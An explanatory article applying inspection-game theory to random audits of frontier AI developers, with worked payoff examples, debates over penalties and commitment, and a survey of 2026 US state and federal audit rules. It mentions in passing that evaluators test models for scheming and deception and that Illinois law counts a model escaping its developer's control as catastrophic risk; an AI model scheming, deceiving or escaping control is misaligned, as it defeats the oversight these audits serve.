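# Optimal random auditing of AI developers when a single undetected failure would be catastrophic

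## What is an audit game, and who audits AI developers today?

An audit game is a mathematical model of a contest between an inspector who cannot check everything and an inspectee who could gain by breaking the rules. It is more commonly known by its older name, inspection game. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s to study arms control, and later ones cover tax returns, fare dodging and pollution. The model also fits a regulator of AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. This case is unusually difficult because a single undetected violation might cause losses to society greater than the cost of all the audits combined. The question is how often such a regulator should audit if it picks its targets at random, and when it should spend its money on something else.

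Auditing an AI developer is expensive because it requires scarce specialists, secure access to unreleased models, and time from the developer's engineers. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, estimate as a rough approximation that a government body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees. The developer also knows more than the auditor, because it knows whether its staff ran the required tests and the auditor has to get evidence of this from the developer.

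In most fields these problems are tolerable because a missed violation does limited harm. A tax office that overlooks a false return loses some tax and can often reopen the file later. At an AI developer, the harm from a missed violation may be irreversible. As an indication of scale, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

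### The players and the payoffs

The basic game has one developer, one regulator and one period, which could be a year or the run-up to a single model release. The developer either complies with a required safety measure or commits a violation by deliberately skipping it. The regulator either audits or does not. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. Seven quantities describe the situation, and the values below are illustrative, with the price of one audit as the unit.

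| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | Gain from violating | What the developer earns or saves by skipping the safety measure | 10 |
| F | Penalty | What the developer loses if an audit catches the violation | 50 |
| d | Detection power | Probability that an audit finds a violation that is there | 0.8 |
| c | Audit cost | Cost to the regulator of one audit | 1 |
| L | Catastrophic loss | Expected loss to society from a violation that no audit catches in time | 1,000 |
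| q | Audit rate | Probability that the regulator audits in the period | The regulator's choice |
| v | Violation rate | Probability that the developer violates in the period | The developer's choice |

A payoff measures how good an outcome is for one party, and higher numbers are better. Each cell of the next table gives the developer's payoff first and the regulator's second.

| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
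|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 0, −c (0, −1) | 0, 0 |
| **Developer violates** | b − dF, −c − (1 − d)L (−30, −201) | b, −L (10, −1,000) |

In the lower left cell, a developer that violates under audit keeps its gain of 10 and pays 50 with probability 0.8, so its average payoff is 10 − 40 = −30. The regulator pays 1 for the audit. The audit misses the violation one time in five, and society then loses 1,000, so the regulator's average payoff is −1 − 200 = −201.

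These entries assume that the audit comes before the harm and that a regulator that finds a violation stops it in time, so a caught violation does society no damage. This assumption favors auditing, because an audit six months after a model's release can punish the developer but may be too late to prevent any harm. L already includes the chance that an uncaught violation ends in disaster. If the disaster would do 100,000 in damage and the violation has a 1 in 100 chance of causing it, L is 1,000. Two people who disagree about L may therefore disagree only about how likely the disaster is, not about how bad it would be.

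The other simplifications are more routine. The developer bears none of L, the regulator does not count the penalty as income, and an audit never flags a developer that complied. Both sides know all the numbers and care only about averages. That last assumption is reasonable for parking fines but much less so for an irrecoverable loss.

The table also leaves out accidental failures, which are dangerous faults that the developer did not choose and may not know about. They occur at rate ε. An audit can find such a fault, but a penalty for deliberate violations cannot deter it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) draws a related distinction in statistical terms. A hypothesis test, the ordinary tool for deciding whether data show something wrong, becomes a game when an inspectee who wants to hide illegal acts can manipulate the data.

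### Why neither side can settle on one action

A best reply is the action that gives a party its highest payoff, given what the other party does. If the regulator is sure to audit, the developer's best reply is to comply, since 0 beats −30. If the developer is sure to comply, the regulator's best reply is to save the cost of the audit, since 0 beats −1. Without audits, the developer's best reply is to violate, since 10 beats 0. If the developer is sure to violate, the regulator's best reply is to audit, since −201 beats −1,000, and the cycle repeats.

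In every cell, one party would do better by changing its action. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are each a best reply to the other, so this game has none in which both parties choose an action with certainty. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) traces this to the same circular pattern of preferences, in which the inspector wants to inspect only violators and the inspectee wants to violate only when nobody inspects.

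The circle depends on two conditions. The average penalty under audit must exceed the gain from violating (dF = 40 against b = 10), and auditing a sure violator must be worth its cost (dL = 800 against c = 1). If the penalty is 10 instead of 50, the first condition fails because the average penalty drops to 8. The developer then violates even when certain of an audit, the regulator always audits, and neither has a reason to change.

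Where both conditions hold, an equilibrium still exists, but the parties have to randomise, which means choosing probabilities rather than fixed actions. The regulator audits with probability q. If q is 0.10, violating earns the developer an average of 0.10 × (−30) + 0.90 × 10 = 6, so it violates. If q is 0.40, the average is −6, so it complies. At q = 0.25 the average is zero, and violating and complying are equally good. This rate is the deterrence threshold, the lowest audit rate at which violating is no better than complying. In the basic model it equals b/(dF).

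The regulator makes the same kind of calculation. If the developer violates with probability 0.01, auditing costs 1 + 0.01 × 200 = 3 on average and not auditing costs 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the regulator audits. If the probability is 0.001, auditing costs 1.2 and not auditing costs 1, so it does not audit. Both options cost 1.25 when the probability is 1 in 800.

Together, the two break-even points give a mixed equilibrium, a pair of randomised strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own probability while the other's stays fixed. The regulator audits with probability 0.25 and the developer violates with probability 1/800. The other side's payoffs determine each side's probability, which matters when L changes.

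The violation probability v can be read as the share of violators among many similar developers, or the share of violations among many similar decisions inside one company. It can also represent the regulator's uncertainty about a developer that has already decided whether to comply. These readings are more natural than a company choosing at random whether to skip a safety test, though a regulator can literally choose audits at random. The arithmetic is the same for all these readings of v.

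### Becker's offender and the fixed chance of being caught

Gary Becker's 1968 economics article *Crime and Punishment* gives a simpler account of the developer's half of this problem. In it, an offender compares the gain from an offence with the punishment, weighted by the chance of suffering it. If p is the chance of punishment, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money and U the value the offender puts on money, the offence is worth pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). The offender goes ahead if this is more than the value of staying within the law. For someone who cares only about the average amount of money, the offence is worth Y − pf.

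The chance of punishment, p, is the chance of an audit, q, times the chance that the audit finds the violation, d, so p = qd. Becker's offender therefore violates when b is greater than qdF. This is the same threshold as before, 0.25 in the running example, so the developer violates under the same condition in both accounts.

They differ in where the chance of being caught comes from. In Becker's model, the offender takes this chance, p, as given. The authorities choose how much to spend on catching offenders to minimise society's total loss, but they choose only once and can't reconsider after seeing how offenders respond. Suppose a regulator audits 30% of the time. Violating would earn the developer −2 on average, so it complies. Every audit from then on costs the regulator 1 and finds no violation. Once the regulator is confident of compliance, it is under pressure to cut the programme,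 and a developer that foresees the cut has a reason to violate.

In an audit game, the fixed chance is replaced by an audit rate that must be a best reply to what the developer does. The developer still decides using Becker's calculation. That calculation is enough on its own if the regulator can commit to a rate in advance and keep to it even when audits find nothing.

### Origins in arms control

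Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, set out the classic version in the early 1960s with arms control in mind. An inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The inspectee plans at most one violation and can count the inspector's visits. If an inspection falls in the same period as the violation, the inspector catches the violation and the game ends.

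The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. If the inspectee gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 when caught, von Stengel's general solution has the inspector use the inspection in the first period with probability 1/3. The inspector usually holds back because inspecting early leaves the second period unguarded, while saving the inspection ensures that any violation in that period is caught. The inspectee also violates in the first period with probability 1/3. If it waits, it violates in the second period only when it has seen the inspector use the inspection in the first. Its average gain is 1/3.

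In 1966, Michael Maschler extended the analysis to cases where one side's loss is not exactly the other's gain. He studied an inspector who announces a randomised schedule and sticks to it. In von Stengel's version of this model, the inspectee acts legally as long as any inspections remain.

The same paper extends Dresher's game to several violations with different rewards. The motivating case is a series of thefts of nuclear material, the last of which gives the thief enough for a bomb. The inspector normally does not know whether a theft took place in a period without an inspection. Von Stengel shows that if penalties are proportional to the rewards, the inspector does not need to know, because the best inspection probabilities are the same whether or not earlier thefts succeeded. AI regulators would also not know whether a violation took place in a period without an inspection, but their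 penalties might not be proportional to the rewards.

The method spread from arms control to auditing and accounting, insurance, and environmental surveillance, which Avenhaus and colleagues survey. Von Stengel also lists fare evasion and homeland security as applications. In all of these fields, the party being inspected knows that the inspector has fewer inspections than places to inspect.

### What auditing of AI developers consists of in December 2026

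Stein and colleagues divide AI audits into those that examine a company's governance, its security, and the model itself. Audits of the model are mostly evaluations, in which researchers give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains.

Developers already commission a fair amount of outside checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites METR's tests for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research's tests for scheming and deception, and Irregular's tests of hacking ability, along with standard security certificates. The paper found little evidence that outside checks covered whether a company follows its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. The checks also largely left out companies'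 own use of powerful models before release. The first gap is awkward because a company that quietly skips a step in its own framework is a very clear example of a violation.

Evaluations are weaker than the word "audit" suggests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that evaluations are getting less accurate as the systems grow more complex. Neither gives a figure for detection power, but the 0.8 in the running example may well be too high.

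Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first meeting these criteria, whichever is later, each company must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks. The requirement to have a framework also takes effect on 1 January 2028.

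Under the act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may require that they be reviewed on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, where it materially deviated and why, how good its internal controls are, and what methods the auditor used. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty that is small relative to its revenue. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer did what its framework promised, and the developer largely decides what to promise.

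Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent of this duty in the other two state laws on the same template, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and summarise how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, so New York learns of problems mainly from the developers themselves.

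Federal auditing of AI developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In the accord, the signers also acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super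 intelligence’ accord*.

A bill in Congress would increase the government's role in auditing. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, a federal official would license independent verification organisations, and every very large developer would have to retain one for ongoing assessment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing their own risk management. Gomez and colleagues interpret the code as letting the companies decide who does the assessing.

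None of these arrangements provides for random selection or surprise. In Illinois, every large developer will have an annual audit by a firm it hires, so the company-level audit rate is 1 and the developer knows to expect the audit. California and New York require no audits. The accord's published terms set a date for hiring an auditor but do not provide for unannounced checks.

Also, no one in these schemes quite matches the regulator in the payoff table, who weighs an audit cost of 1 against a loss of 1,000. Under the Illinois act, the developer pays for the audit, society bears the loss, and the auditing firm, which decides how thorough to be, bears neither directly. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to play a larger role where potential harm to third parties is high and claims are costly to verify, as in aviation. They recommend a larger public role for the most safety-critical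 model evaluations too. Their nine case studies show who audits each industry but don't measure how well the auditing works.

The choice of what to examine within an audit can still be random. No auditor can read everything that a developer produces in a year, and auditors in other fields ordinarily examine samples. The Illinois act leaves the method to generally accepted auditing standards, which would allow random sampling. For now, the most realistic reading of q is therefore the probability that an auditor picks a given item of a developer's work, such as one safety test, one release decision or one log of internal use. Timing is a harder problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of roughly 110 days between major model releases, or about three releases per annual audit. Some of those models may have been in public use for months before the auditor arrives, so the assumption that the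 audit comes before the harm no longer holds for them.

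## Does a larger possible loss raise the equilibrium audit rate?

In the basic game, a larger catastrophic loss leaves the equilibrium audit rate unchanged and lowers the violation rate. This result follows from two short equations, but it has exceptions, some of which probably apply to AI developers.

The audit rate has to be the deterrence threshold, at which violating and complying are worth the same to the developer:

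b − qdF = 0, so q = b/(dF) = 10/(0.8 × 50) = 0.25

L is absent because the developer bears none of the loss. It does appear in the regulator's equation, which sets the average cost of auditing equal to that of not auditing:

c + v(1 − d)L = vL, so v = c/(dL) = 1/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.00125

If L rises a thousandfold, to 1,000,000, the audit rate stays at 0.25 and the violation rate falls to 0.00000125, or one in 800,000. The regulator's expected loss is vL = c/d = 1.25 in both cases. The next table changes one value at a time and splits that loss into spending on audits and harm from violations that no audit catches.

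| Change | Audit rate q | Violation rate v | Audit spending | Uncaught harm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1/800 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| L from 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 1/800,000 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| F from 50 to 100 | 0.125 | 1/800 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| b from 10 to 20 | 0.50 | 1/800 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| c from 1 to 2 | 0.25 | 1/400 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
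| d from 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.50 | 1/400 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

The sum of audit spending and uncaught harm depends only on the cost and the detection power of an audit. Doubling the penalty saves 0.125 on audits but adds 0.125 in uncaught harm, so in this model society benefits from audits that are cheaper or detect more, but not from larger penalties.

*Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, a game theory textbook chapter (Rasmusen, 2005), covers a tax version with perfect detection. Preventing or catching a false return is worth 4 to the tax authority, and an audit costs it C. Obeying the law costs the taxpayer 1, and being caught cheating costs F. In equilibrium, taxpayers cheat with probability C/4 and the authority audits with probability 1/F. If the 4 becomes 4,000, the probability of cheating drops to C/4,000, but the audit rate is still 1/F.

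A larger possible loss lowers the equilibrium violation rate and leaves the audit rate unchanged. People expect a bigger disaster to call for more audits because they hold the violation rate fixed. If developers still violated once in 800 periods after L had risen to 1,000,000, not auditing would cost 1,250 on average and auditing would cost 251, so the regulator would audit every time. But developers would comply if an audit were certain, so equilibrium returns only when the violation rate has fallen to one in 800,000 and the audit rate is back at 0.25.

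### Why the expected loss does not grow with L

The regulator tolerates violations only up to the point where an audit's expected benefit equals its cost, which occurs when the violation rate v times the possible loss L equals 1.25. Doubling L therefore halves the violation rate at which the regulator would start auditing everyone.

Aversion to catastrophe does not change this. Rasmusen points out that payoffs in mixed-strategy games generally are measured in utility, not money, so they already reflect any dislike of risk. A regulator that considers a disaster worse than its monetary cost has a larger L, which changes only v.

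But the loss stays at 1.25 only if, among other things, the developer violates at exactly the right tiny rate, and it has no reason of its own to do so. At an audit rate of 0.25, its average payoff is zero however often it violates. Suppose L is 1,000,000 and the developer violates once in 800 periods instead of once in 800,000. Its average payoff is still zero, but the expected uncaught harm rises from 1 to 1,000. Rasmusen calls this kind of indifference the more troubling objection to mixed strategies, because even a small deviation makes the other player respond and the equilibrium collapses.

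Unlike the police in a game about speeding, a regulator of AI developers would not soon notice a deviation from the equilibrium. With 20 developers each making one decision a year, a violation rate of one in 800,000 means one violation every 40,000 years on average, so nobody could learn from experience whether the actual rate was that low or a thousand times higher. The parties would have to calculate the equilibrium and trust each other to have done the same calculation.

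The regulator also needs enough auditors. If it has staff for only 10 audits among 100 developers, the audit rate cannot exceed 0.10. Violating then earns each developer 6 on average, so they all violate. The expected uncaught harm per developer is 0.92 × L, which grows without limit as L increases. For the same reason, the result requires audits that come before the harm and a penalty that can deter violations.

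An infinite loss also differs from the limit as L grows. If detection is perfect and L is infinite, the game has no equilibrium, even though the expected loss is the same for every finite L. Any chance of a violation, however small, makes the regulator audit with certainty, which makes the developer comply with certainty, which makes the regulator stop auditing. No pair of probabilities is therefore stable.

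### Tsebelis and the Robinson Crusoe fallacy

In a mixed equilibrium, a player's payoffs determine the opponent's behaviour, not the player's own. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) uses this principle to attack the economics of crime. It compares someone without an umbrella deciding whether to go out when it may rain with a driver in a hurry deciding whether to speed when the police may be nearby. Decision theory, which studies choices in an environment that does not react, suits the umbrella problem because the chance of rain is the same whether or not anyone goes out. The chance of meeting a patrol, however, depends on how much people speed.

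In Tsebelis's model, drivers and police have the same circular preferences as the developer and the regulator. If the legislature raises the fine for speeding, drivers slow down at first. The police then patrol less because they find less to do, and drivers speed up again. In the end there is as much speeding as before, with fewer patrols. Increasing the reward for obedience has the same result, so Tsebelis is equally critical of economists who recommend heavier penalties and sociologists who recommend welfare policies against crime.

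George Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating a strategic opponent as a fixed probability the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. One of his examples is Gary Becker's model of the offender, who faces a fixed chance of punishment. He also applies the argument to regulated industries, where he expects fines to have no effect on how often firms break the rules in equilibrium.

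Tsebelis mostly discusses penalties, but he also writes that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the payoffs of the monitoring agency. Raising the possible loss L does this, provided the regulator feels the loss. An auditing firm that bears no part of the disaster has a small L of its own, so it tolerates a high violation rate.

His empirical support is weak. He cites Daniel Nagin's 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found the evidence insufficient to confirm that penalties deter crime. That finding is consistent with the theory, but it is also what we could see if penalties do deter crime and the data are too poor to show it. Laboratory experiments can test the prediction more directly.

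The theoretical point has held up better. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that his main criticism had survived the many commentaries on it, and economists have since built models that address it. In *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), police officers and thieves both choose their locations at random, so the chance of arrest comes from the equilibrium rather than being assumed.

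### Repetition, more players and supervision

The first dispute was about whether a one-shot game between two players is a reasonable model of law enforcement. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), William Bianco argues that the game should be repeated. Peter Ordeshook argues that two players are not enough and that Tsebelis made technical errors. Tsebelis defends his original analysis.

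Repeating the game could greatly improve the outcome. Suppose developers can see each year's audit rate afterwards, and comply as long as it was 0.25. The regulator then spends 0.25 a year and suffers no violations. If it skipped a year of audits, it would save 0.25 once, but if developers then returned to the one-period equilibrium, it would lose 1.25 a year instead of 0.25 from then on. The regulator would keep auditing even if it gave each year only a fifth of the weight of the year before. But the audit rate is still 0.25, and L plays no part in the calculation. Repeated games have many other equilibria, so repetition mainly makes the prediction less definite. It doesn't by itself give a reason to audit more when L is larger.

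Adding developers doesn't change the equilibrium audit rate as long as the regulator has enough auditors and the losses simply add up, because the regulator then plays the same game with each developer. Franckx (2002) uses this reasoning in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* to reduce a population of firms to one representative firm.

A player above the regulator matters more, because a legislature worried about the possible loss L can order more audits than the regulator would choose. Tullock (1995), in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, objects that Tsebelis's argument depends on the false assumption that police pursue their own goals without supervision. The annual audit in the Illinois act works like a legislature's order, since no official can cancel it after a few years of clean results.

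The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen show in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (1992) that Tsebelis's result, which they call the Payoff Irrelevance Proposition, fails when the policy-maker moves first. By Franckx's account, they have in mind police who announce a policy and stick to it even when it is no longer the best response. Tsebelis had considered police who choose a rate above the equilibrium one, and had argued that they would want to reduce it once violations stopped. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether an enforcer can commit to its policy, and an announced audit rate changes the game enough to need its own analysis.

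### Large changes and smaller violations

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's other objection is that, even when both sides move at the same time, the proposition holds only if the players choose among a few separate actions and the changes in payoffs are sufficiently small.

When the regulator and the developer each have two actions, a larger possible loss L raises the equilibrium audit rate only if it takes L past c/d = 1.25. Below that threshold, an audit costs more than it saves even if the developer is certain to violate, so the regulator never audits and the developer always violates. Above it, the audit rate is 0.25, whether L is 1,000 or 1,000,000.

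L has more effect on the audit rate when the developer can commit more kinds of violation. Suppose the developer can also commit a minor violation, such as running a required safety test on too few cases. This saves it 4, carries a penalty of 10 and causes a thousandth of the full loss. When L is 1,000, a minor violation causes an average loss of 1 to society, and an audit with detection power 0.8 prevents only 0.8 of that, which is less than the audit costs. The developer can therefore commit minor violations routinely and the full one occasionally. It is indifferent between them when 4 − 8q = 10 − 40q, which gives an audit rate q of 0.1875.

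When L is 1,000,000, a minor violation causes an expected loss of 1,000, which makes it well worth an audit. The developer must now be indifferent between the minor violation and full compliance, so 4 − 8q = 0 and the audit rate is 0.50. The larger loss has more than doubled the audit rate because the regulator now has reason to deter minor violations, which it previously ignored. Increasing L further has no effect because the rate has already reached the higher of the two deterrence thresholds. A penalty of 20 for the minor violation would lower the rate to 0.25.

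The example applies a result Franckx found when he tried to settle the dispute. In his mixed equilibria, a firm chooses at random between two levels of compliance spending, and only the lower one is worth inspecting. The fines help determine the two levels, but once those are set, the probability of each does not depend on the fines. Small changes in the fines have the effect Tsebelis predicted, while large ones can move the equilibrium to different levels, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen predicted.

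Tsebelis had already replied in *Penalty and Crime* (1993), which presents one model with several available strategies and another in which each side is uncertain about the other. In both models, penalties again change the behaviour of the police but do not affect crime. According to Franckx, Tsebelis attributed the contrary results to the non-linear payoffs that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen had used.

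A small example suggests that he was right about the cause, but the exception may still be realistic. In this example, the developer can skip any fraction x of the safety measure for a gain of 10x − 5x², so the first shortcuts are the most valuable, and the penalty and the loss are proportional to x. The developer's best choice is x = 1 − 4q, and the regulator is indifferent when x = c/(dL). The audit rate is then 0.219 when L is 10 and 0.2497 when L is 1,000, and it approaches 0.25 as L grows. A larger L therefore raises the audit rate here, but nearly all of the increase happens before the loss becomes catastrophic.

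### What the regulator does not know about the developer

Rasmusen argues that actions in a mixed strategy only have to look random to others, in reply to the common complaint that companies and criminals do not choose their actions at random. A developer's actions look random in this way when v stands for the regulator's uncertainty about the developer.

The economists Bruno Chiarini and Elisabetta Marzano use this reading against Tsebelis in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016). Relying on a 1973 result by the game theorist John Harsanyi, they argue that each taxpayer has some private reason to prefer evading or paying, and so almost always has one best choice. But Harsanyi also showed that as these private differences shrink, the share of players who take each action approaches the probabilities of the mixed equilibrium. If the differences are small, the reading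 changes how we interpret the probabilities but barely changes the effect of L.

A larger possible loss raises the equilibrium audit rate when the gain from violating varies widely between developers and the regulator cannot tell whose gain is high. Any developer whose gain exceeds 40q will violate, and the equilibrium share of violators is still c/(dL). As L rises, that share shrinks, so the audit rate must rise to deter developers with higher gains.

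How far the audit rate rises depends on how gains are distributed among developers. If gains are spread evenly between 9 and 11, the rate never exceeds 0.275, however large L becomes. Suppose instead that gains follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 3, so that the share of developers with a gain above x is e^(−x/3) and a few have much more to gain than the average. A developer with the average gain would comply at an audit rate of 0.075, but the equilibrium rate is 0.50 when L is 1,000 and 0.85 when L is 100,000. When L is 1,000,000, the regulator audits everyone.

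The same calculation applies when the regulator can only guess a single developer's gain. This is probably the most important exception for frontier AI, where there are few companies to compare and an outsider can hardly know how much a developer gains by avoiding a month's delay to a release. A regulator that is sure of b can ignore L when it sets its audit rate, but one that is unsure has to allow for the chance that the developer's gain is unusually large, and how much it should allow for this depends on L.

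### When the developer's gain grows with the loss

The analysis so far has assumed that the developer's gain does not depend on the size of the disaster. Chiarini and Marzano's second objection is that the two sides' payoffs are usually linked. In the tax game they discuss, the evader gains the tax that the authority loses, and the authority keeps the fine. A higher fine then makes audits more profitable and does reduce evasion. When L is catastrophic, this effect of the fine is negligible. If the regulator in the running example counted the penalty of 50 as income, the violation rate would fall only from 1 in 800 to 1 in 840.

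A link between the developer's gain and society's loss matters more, because the equilibrium audit rate then rises with the loss. In the extreme case, a zero-sum contest, the developer gains exactly what society loses, L. If an audit catches the developer, it forfeits that gain and pays a penalty, F. With detection power d, the audit rate that makes the developer indifferent between violating and complying is L/(d(L + F)). With perfect detection and a penalty of 50, the rate is 0.17 when L is 10, 0.95 when L is 1,000 and 0.99995 when L is 1,000,000. With the same penalty and a detection power of 0.8, the formula gives a rate above 1 for any L above 200, so even a certain audit does not deter the developer.

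In a zero-sum contest, a larger possible loss raises the audit rate only if the penalty grows less than proportionally with the loss. In von Stengel's model of nuclear thefts, penalties are proportional to the value of the theft, so the inspector's best probabilities do not depend on that value. Similarly, if F were always twice L, the formula above would give 1/(3d) for every L.

An AI company is unlikely to want a disaster, though some other violators might. But the company's gain from a violation could still rise somewhat with the possible loss, L, because a more capable model may be both more dangerous and more profitable to release early. If a model raises L a thousandfold and also doubles the gain from skipping a safety measure, the audit rate has to double to 0.50 unless the penalty doubles too.

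### When the violation rate cannot fall to zero

The expected loss stays constant only if the violation rate can fall enough to offset a larger L. Some developers may not respond to audits at all, because they are reckless, badly informed or convinced that they can defeat any penalty in court. Tsebelis writes in a note that if firms violate regardless and take their chances in litigation, then in equilibrium the industry always violates and the agency presumably always enforces. Franckx proves a similar result for firms that prefer to pay the fine even when an inspection is certain.

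A larger possible loss L can raise the audit rate if even a few developers commit violations whatever the regulator does. Suppose that one decision in 10,000 is such a violation. Up to an L of 12,500, the equilibrium violation rate is at least that high anyway, so the audit rate stays at 0.25. Above 12,500, these violations alone justify the cost of an audit, and the regulator audits every time. The expected loss then rises with L instead of staying constant. At an L of 1,000,000, it is 21, made up of 1 for the audit and 20 for the violations that the audit misses. Accidental failures affect the regulator's calculation in the same way.

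## What changes when the regulator commits to an audit rate?

If the regulator announces its audit rate in advance and keeps to it, its best rate is still the equilibrium rate of 0.25, but the developer now complies and the regulator's expected loss falls from 1.25 to 0.25. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership. Game theorists more generally call it a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower, knowing that strategy, chooses its best reply. The regulator can commit to a probability, so the developer knows how likely an audit is but not whether one is coming. The inspector is the natural leader because, as von Stengel points out, an inspectee with a duty to obey the rules cannot openly declare that it will break them.

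### The best rate to announce

If the regulator announces a rate q below 0.25, the developer's gain of 10 exceeds its average penalty of 40q, so it violates for certain. The regulator's expected loss is then

q(c + (1 − d)L) + (1 − q)L = 1,000 − 799q

At 0.25 and above, the developer complies and the regulator pays only for its audits, which cost q on average.

| Announced rate | Developer's reply | Regulator's expected loss |
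|---|---|---|
| 0 | Violates | 1,000 |
| 0.10 | Violates | 920.10 |
| 0.24 | Violates | 808.24 |
| 0.25 | Complies | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | Complies | 0.40 |
| 1 | Complies | 1.00 |

Almost all of the benefit comes from reaching the deterrence threshold. The catastrophic loss L affects how much the regulator loses by falling short of the threshold, but not where the threshold is. If L is 1,000,000, announcing an audit rate of 0.24 gives the regulator a loss of about 808,000. The best rate to announce is still 0.25, which gives a loss of 0.25.

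L does determine whether the regulator should deter violations at all. With commitment, deterrence is worth its cost whenever L is above 0.25. Without commitment, the regulator audits only if L is above 1.25, because the violations each audit catches must justify its cost. When L is between 0.25 and 1.25, only a committed regulator would audit.

The regulator spends 0.25 on audits with or without commitment, so the whole saving of 1.00 comes from the uncaught harm that commitment prevents. The developer's average payoff is zero in both cases. *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* reaches a similar result for inspections that can miss a violation. When both sides choose simultaneously, compliance is not certain in any of the three possible equilibria, but an inspector that credibly announces its strategy can deter violations with certainty.

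Commitment also allows a heavier penalty to reduce the total loss. In the equilibrium without commitment, doubling the penalty to 100 left the loss at 1.25. A committed regulator's loss is cb/(dF), so the same change halves it to 0.125. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove more generally that a heavier penalty never hurts a committed auditor who checks what people claim about themselves, because the auditor can reduce its audit rate in proportion and leave everyone's incentives unchanged.

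Taken literally, this would favour enormous penalties and hardly any audits. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) study one reason not to go that far, which is that audits sometimes accuse honest people. In their model, a firm such as a lender announces how often it will verify each item on an application. If false accusations don't hurt the firm, it will choose heavy penalties and few checks, whereas a planner who counts the harm they do will choose lighter penalties and more checks. That harm is also a reason for the planner not to audit more than necessary, and welfare in the model is highest when the audit rate is just high enough to deter dishonesty.

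### Why an indifferent developer complies

At an audit rate of exactly 0.25, violating and complying are both worth zero to the developer, but the game has a solution only if the developer complies. In his 1966 study of announced inspections, Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee does what suits the inspector. Later authors derived this from the order of moves. Suppose the developer would violate at 0.25. The regulator could then announce 0.2501, which makes violating strictly worse than complying, and lose only 0.2501. But it would do better still by announcing 0.25001, and so on without end, so it would have no best announcement.

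Das and colleagues drop that assumption and let the audited parties choose whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. In their example, half of the claimants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. A false claim to the larger payment carries a penalty of 4, and an audit costs 1. Claimants entitled to 1 are indifferent about lying when the auditor checks a quarter of the larger claims. At exactly that rate, the auditor is guaranteed a payoff of only 0.25 per claimant. Just above it, everyone is honest and the payoff is close to 1.875. The auditor can get arbitrarily close to 1.875 but never reach it, so no audit rate is optimal.

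The pessimistic assumption that an indifferent developer will violate adds very little to a regulator's costs. Raising the audit rate from 0.25 to 0.26 adds 0.01 to the audit bill and leaves the developer 0.4 worse off on average if it violates. If the regulator stayed at 0.25 and the indifferent developer chose to violate, the regulator's loss would be 800.25.

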